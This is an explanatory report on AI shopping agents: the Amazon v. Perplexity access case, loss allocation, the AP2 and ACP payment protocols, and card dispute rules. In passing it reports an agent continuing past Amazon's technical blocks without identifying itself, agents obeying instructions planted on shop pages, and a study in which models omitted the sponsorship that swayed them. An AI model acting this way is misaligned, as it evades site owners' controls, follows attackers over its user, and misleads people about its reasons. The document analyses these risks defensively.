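The best-known court case about shopping agents is about whether a company commits unauthorised computer access when its agent enters an online shop, not who is responsible for the agent's choices. In November 2025 Amazon accused Perplexity of letting its Comet browser shop in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity continued despite technical blocks and a demand to stop. Amazon also complained that the agent, called the Assistant, did not identify itself.

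Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. It decided that Amazon could refuse the Assistant access even if the account holder had given permission.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out that order. Its reasoning depends on how the Assistant reaches Amazon, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out from the opinion:

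1. The user's own browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not count as access. It noted that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, a word that refers to a person or company. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user had accessed Amazon's computers with its help. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

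Amazon had cited an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court treated that case as different because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The judges were also wary of reading the hacking law in a way that could make ordinary users of agents criminals.

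The ruling concerns computer access and does not settle who pays for an agent's bad choice. The court touched on bad purchases only once. To keep its order, Amazon had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and it argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. The court found this evidence weak and abstract. It was considering harm to Amazon, not a customer's request for a refund.

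The judges said they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including claims for civil wrongs, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms that its users accept. Cooley points out that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose servers contact the website directly. Many agents run in an operator's data centre and fetch pages from there, so the reasoning that protected Perplexity may not apply to them.

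Amazon asked the court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request and argued that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions, as MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports. On 10 September the court rejected the request, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

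Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter if it concerns how the Assistant's traffic travels, because the August ruling depended on that. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant. Muse's users got a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent broke the conditions they had agreed to as Amazon customers.

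That notice shows a risk for users. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users if they, rather than the company, are accessing Amazon. He worries that people could face serious legal risk unless they check that every site they visit permits their software. But he accepts that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that websites need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. A buyer whose agent ignored a shop's terms could lose their account and might find it harder to get the shop's help with a bad order.

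### Who should bear the loss

One reason to make operators pay for an agent's mistakes is that they choose the model, the page representation, the safeguards and the tools, and can notice the same mistake across thousands of users. Suppose an agent misreads the page in one of every 1,000 purchases of £200. An operator could cover the average loss of 20p per purchase by raising its price, whereas without that cover one user loses £200. A check costing 5p per purchase that prevented half of those mistakes would save 10p per purchase, so it would be worth buying. But an operator that does not bear the losses has little reason to pay for the check, because its customers cannot easily compare error rates.

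Operators also hold most of the records of what the agent received, what it was told to prefer and who paid a commission. The user sees the same charge and the same parcel whichever of the four causes was responsible. A rule that presumes operators are at fault unless they produce their records would be narrower than full liability, and would still give them a reason to keep those records.

There are good objections to making the operator pay for everything. The operator would be insuring buyers against lies by sellers it can't control, and against requests too vague for any agent to get right. A guaranteed refund would also attract fraud. A dishonest seller could plant an instruction on its own page, have a friend's agent obey it, keep the £200 and leave the operator to repay the friend. Large operators could absorb such losses more easily than small ones, so a strict rule might leave users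 with fewer agents to choose from.

Sellers are the natural party to hold responsible for false descriptions, because they know the facts and receive the money. They can also undo a sale more cheaply than anybody else. A shop that takes back an unused vacuum cleaner can sell it again, so it loses some postage and packaging, while an operator that refunds the buyer loses the full £200. This supports a generous returns policy even when the seller is blameless, but it doesn't justify making honest sellers pay for every misreading, since they can't test their pages with every agent and don't choose which ones visit. If a planted review caused the purchase, the platform that published it had a better chance of finding it than the seller did.

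The argument for making users bear the loss is that they chose the agent, set the task and benefit from the time saved. Contract law generally holds people responsible for what their tools do, and bearing the loss gives users a reason to write clear requests and set spending limits. The argument is strongest when the user saw and approved the product, price and running time, and weakest when the operator hid a commission that the user could not have discovered. The success of a card dispute also depends partly on what the user authorised, which a signed mandate can help prove.

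The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool does not settle which of these positions is right. A driver is responsible for steering a car, but the manufacturer is responsible if the brakes fail. Whether a misread listing is more like bad steering or bad brakes depends on how much of the choice the user left to the agent. This is a reason to tie responsibility to the agent's autonomy, as the firms that spoke to the UK regulators wanted.

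On balance, the seller should pay for losses caused by a false description, and the operator for those caused by a hidden commission. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent misreads a page or follows planted instructions. The operator is usually best placed to reduce both risks, so it should bear those losses up to a published limit, unless its records show that the user approved the relevant facts. The rule would need an exception for people like Saxton, who run their own agents at home and are therefore both operator and user.

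## Showing what the user authorised an agent to buy

A card statement lists the seller, the amount and the date, but not what the user told the agent to look for, how much it could spend or which products it compared. This mattered less when the person who paid had just looked at the basket. Banks already had to check that the person paying was allowed to pay, and now they also need to know what that person allowed an agent to do. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has drawn attention to this change, as reported in PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026).

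### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. AP2 is built on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet provider, and to the payment companies involved.

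A user who is present approves the final basket. A user who wants the agent to buy later approves "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a specific basket:

1. The agent tells the user what it understands the task to be and drafts the open mandates.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary software, not by a language model, shows the user the conditions. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates.
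3. The agent chooses a product, and the seller signs the basket.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket. They include a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the basket.
5. The wallet checks the payment against the user's conditions and releases a payment token.
6. The seller checks the basket against the conditions and takes the payment.
7. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

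AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every model as a potential attacker. An agent that obeys a malicious page can't raise the limit the user signed. It can still pick a bad product. AP2 aims only to limit the resulting loss.

Either the user or the agent's operator can sign a mandate. The user signs with a digital credential from a bank or another issuer, while the operator signs with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. Having the operator sign is simpler, but the bank then has to trust the operator's word that the user agreed, which is weak evidence if the user is blaming the operator.

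Each company also receives only part of the record. The wallet's part includes the price but not necessarily the product, and the seller doesn't need the user's spending limit. The hash lets an investigator match the two mandates later. AP2 does not specify how long companies should keep the mandates or how a bank should obtain the seller's part.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, records less about what the user wanted. The operator sends the seller's payment company the card details and an allowance. The example in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* permits one payment of up to $100 to a named seller, for one checkout session, before a set date. The payment company returns a token that works only within those limits. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the seller and its payment company.

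The payment company Adyen lists the signature on this request as an HMAC, a code computed with a secret key. Both sides hold the key, so Adyen can tell that the request is genuine and unaltered. But an outsider can't tell which side produced the code, so it is weaker evidence in court than an AP2 signature.

The allowance also has no field for the user's request. It belongs to a checkout session, so the operator creates it after the agent has filled a basket. If the operator copies the limit from the basket total, a £140 basket gets a £140 allowance even if the user told the agent to spend no more than £120.

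For now, some products ask the user to approve every purchase. In Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the agent submits a spending request with an explanation, and the user approves it in Stripe's Link wallet. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, also requires approval for every purchase. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, expects this to change because an agent that always asks is little more than a faster checkout. Visa also expects most agent purchases to need the user's approval only at first, Fortune (2026) reports.

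### How card networks identify agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses a different problem, which is how a seller can tell legitimate shopping agents from the many other bots that visit shops. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, agents sign their messages to the shop, and the seller can check the signature to recognise an agent that Visa has approved. This check doesn't stop an approved agent from buying the wrong thing.

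Mastercard has a protocol called Verifiable Intent, and the payments company Ant International has one called Agentic Mobile Protocol. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that these two companies and Visa will explore common principles for payments in Singapore, including shared certification and continuous monitoring of agents. Visa and Mastercard have also released their own products for managing agent risk, according to Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026).

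| Scheme | Signed content | Signer | What others can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 checkout mandate | Basket, or permitted items and sellers | User or operator; also the agent if the user is absent | Seller: the basket meets the conditions |
| AP2 payment mandate | Amount and payee, or limits on them | As above | Wallet, network and processor: the payment is within the limits |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Payment request with its allowance | Sender of the request | Payment company: the request is genuine and the charge is within the allowance |
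| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent's message to the shop | Agent | Seller: Visa has approved the agent |

### A £115 pair and a £140 pair

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy waterproof running shoes in size 8 for less than £120, and wants it to buy them without asking again. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* has standard conditions for sellers and items, but it matches items only by their ID. It has no standard condition for "waterproof". The agent therefore looks for suitable shoes first and lists two pairs for the user to approve:

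    Checkout mandate
      items:     one of TRAIL-8, RIDGE-8
      sellers:   Shop A, Shop B
    Payment mandate
      payees:    Shop A, Shop B
      maximum:   11999 pence

The agent could now make either of two mistakes. It could accept Shop A's false claim that the £115 TRAIL-8 is waterproof. Or it could try to buy the RIDGE-8 even though the price has risen from £110 to £140 since the user signed.

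| Check | Who makes it | £115 pair | £140 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is on the user's list | Seller | Pass | Pass |
| Seller is on the user's list | Seller | Pass | Pass |
| Basket matches the one the seller signed | Seller | Pass | Pass |
| Total is no more than £119.99 | Wallet | Pass | Fail |
| Shoes are waterproof | Nobody | – | – |

The wallet should reject the £140 payment. If it pays anyway, the signed limit and the signed payment together prove the error. With the £115 pair, every signature is valid and every check passes, even though the shoes leak.

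The mandate could help against Shop A if the signed basket repeated the word "waterproof", because the seller would then have signed the false claim. AP2 leaves the basket's contents to the seller and the shopping protocol. The basket in AP2's published example has a product title, a price, and the shipping and returns policies, but no description.

Developers can add new conditions to AP2, but a "waterproof" condition would not catch this lie, because Shop A would check it against its own description. Wagman suggests a condition such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which is more practical because the terms of sale are easier to check than a shoe's quality. But a seller's software has to treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. Until sellers support a new condition, adding it will block purchases or send them back to the user for approval.

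Even a simple price limit can go wrong. It applies to the whole payment, so £6 for delivery would take the £115 pair over the £120 limit, though the user may have meant the limit only for the shoes. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of pence or cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 120 for £120 would limit the user to £1.20. If the agent wrote £150 by mistake and the user approved it without reading, the record would show that the user had allowed the £140 purchase.

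### Unauthorised payments and card disputes

Rules on unauthorised payments work best against thieves. They work less well when an agent the user chose spends too much, because that is more like a relative overspending on a borrowed card than like theft.

For US debit cards, the official interpretation of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers almost the same situation. A consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable for whatever that person spends, even beyond the agreed limit, until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. If the same rule applies to agents, the user can't claim that the payment for the more expensive shoes was unauthorised. The interpretation was written about people, so it is uncertain whether it applies to software. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, warns that agent payments may expose more gaps in the act.

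US credit card users have more options. A charge is unauthorised if the spender had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct gave others good reason to believe the spender had permission. A signed limit could help the cardholder, because a company that received it can't easily argue that it believed the agent could spend more. Keeping the shoes would weaken the claim that the charge was unauthorised. The cardholder can dispute the leaking pair as goods not delivered as agreed, normally in writing within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge.

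Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the user consented in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the user loses at most £35 unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. If the bank had agreed to accept mandates, a £140 payment outside the signed limit should count as unauthorised. If the user gave the agent a card and mentioned the limit only in a chat, the bank would probably treat the payment as authorised.

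A UK refund rule might also help. It lets a user reclaim certain authorised payments within eight weeks if the authorisation didn't specify an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. Hotel and car-hire charges are the usual examples, but an open mandate also leaves the exact amount unspecified.

The user authorised the £115 payment, so their complaint is about the seller's description. Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract when an item costs over £100 and no more than £30,000. This covers the TRAIL-8 but would exclude a £95 pair. The protection may not apply if another company takes the payment on the seller's behalf, so users should check who takes the payment when an operator or marketplace runs the checkout. A debit card user can ask the bank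 for a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card network's rules.

### Banks' warnings and network rules

On 22 September 2026, six banks called for an auditable record from the customer's instructions to the outcome of the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the banks also warned of safety risks. In October, KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported a warning from Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others that users may have to pay when an agent they authorised misunderstands them.

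Banks have their own reasons to want such records, since proof that the user gave permission can defeat a refund claim as well as support one. They may also have limited influence over the design. Pizzolato notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026) that other payment companies are already moving ahead with the technology.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks. It reports that a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule would make the operator pay for the £140 pair. It would not clearly cover the £115 pair, because the agent stayed within the limit and had a reason to think the shoes were waterproof. The panel also heard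 that a shopping task could give software more access to a bank account than the purchase requires. As a precaution, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* suggests giving the agent a separate account with a small balance.

Visa and Mastercard allow chargebacks for reasons such as fraud, a wrong amount or goods that don't match their description. The £115 pair qualifies under the last reason if the user can prove what the listing promised. The £140 pair doesn't clearly qualify under any of them, because the seller charged the displayed price and delivered the right shoes. Wagman argues that existing dispute procedures don't make clear who bears the loss when the agent's judgement is at fault. According to Kiplinger, in November American Express was the only credit card provider that offered protection against incorrect AI purchases.

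Card networks have reassigned losses before. Wagman gives the example of chip cards, where the party that had not adopted the technology became liable for certain counterfeit fraud. A network could make a wallet provider cover the loss if its wallet ignored a signed limit. This would give providers a reason to check mandates, but it wouldn't help a user whose agent acted on a false listing.

### Records of the agent's decision

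To investigate the £115 purchase, someone needs records from before the payment:

| Record | What it adds in this case |
|---|---|
| The request, in the user's own words | The user asked for waterproof shoes |
| The pages as the agent received them, with times and addresses | Shop A described the shoes as waterproof |
| The options compared | Another pair may have met the request |
| The reasons the agent gave | The agent may have cited the false claim |
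| The confirmation, exactly as the user saw it | The user approved the item ID and price, and perhaps a description |

The saved page is often the most useful of these. If its wording is "waterproof", the seller made a false claim, but if it is "water-resistant", the agent misread the page. If the page contains an instruction to choose the TRAIL-8, the agent may have obeyed an injection. The operator should also save the model version and its own standing instructions, which could reveal a preference for a sponsor.

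The agent's stated reasons are less reliable, because a model can leave out what influenced it. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking study, models often failed to mention sponsorship that had influenced them. An investigator can test an explanation by giving the same model the saved pages several times, with and without the word "waterproof". If it chooses the TRAIL-8 equally often either way, the false claim probably didn't decide the purchase. This test works only while the operator still has access to the same version of the model.

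The operator keeps these records and may also be the company the user blames, so it could send the user or the bank a hash of the complete file at the time of purchase. A matching hash would later show that nobody had altered the file, but not that the operator had recorded everything honestly.

### Privacy and cost

Storage is cheap. If an agent reads 20 pages and saves half a megabyte for each, keeping the 10-megabyte file for a year costs about a quarter of a cent, at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. If one purchase in 1,000 leads to a dispute that takes half an hour to handle at $30 an hour, disputes cost an average of 1.5 cents per purchase, about six times as much as storage.

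Privacy is a stronger reason to limit the records. The pages may include the user's address, or reveal a medical condition through products the user considered but never bought. A bank would not normally receive any of this. AP2 reduces the problem by letting the agent reveal only the conditions each company needs, so Shop A doesn't have to learn that Shop B was also on the list. An operator could share its own files just as selectively. The bank needs only the limit and the payment for the £140 pair, while for the £115 pair it needs the request and Shop A's page, but not the rest of the search.

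An operator has to compromise on how long to keep the files. Card networks usually allow about 120 days to start a chargeback, while a contract claim in England can begin up to six years after the breach. The operator could keep the full file for six months, or until any open dispute ends, and then delete the pages for products the user didn't buy. It could keep the request, the mandates, the receipts and the page for the chosen product for six years. After the other pages are deleted, the user could still prove what Shop A promised, but might not be able to show that the agent had passed over a better pair.
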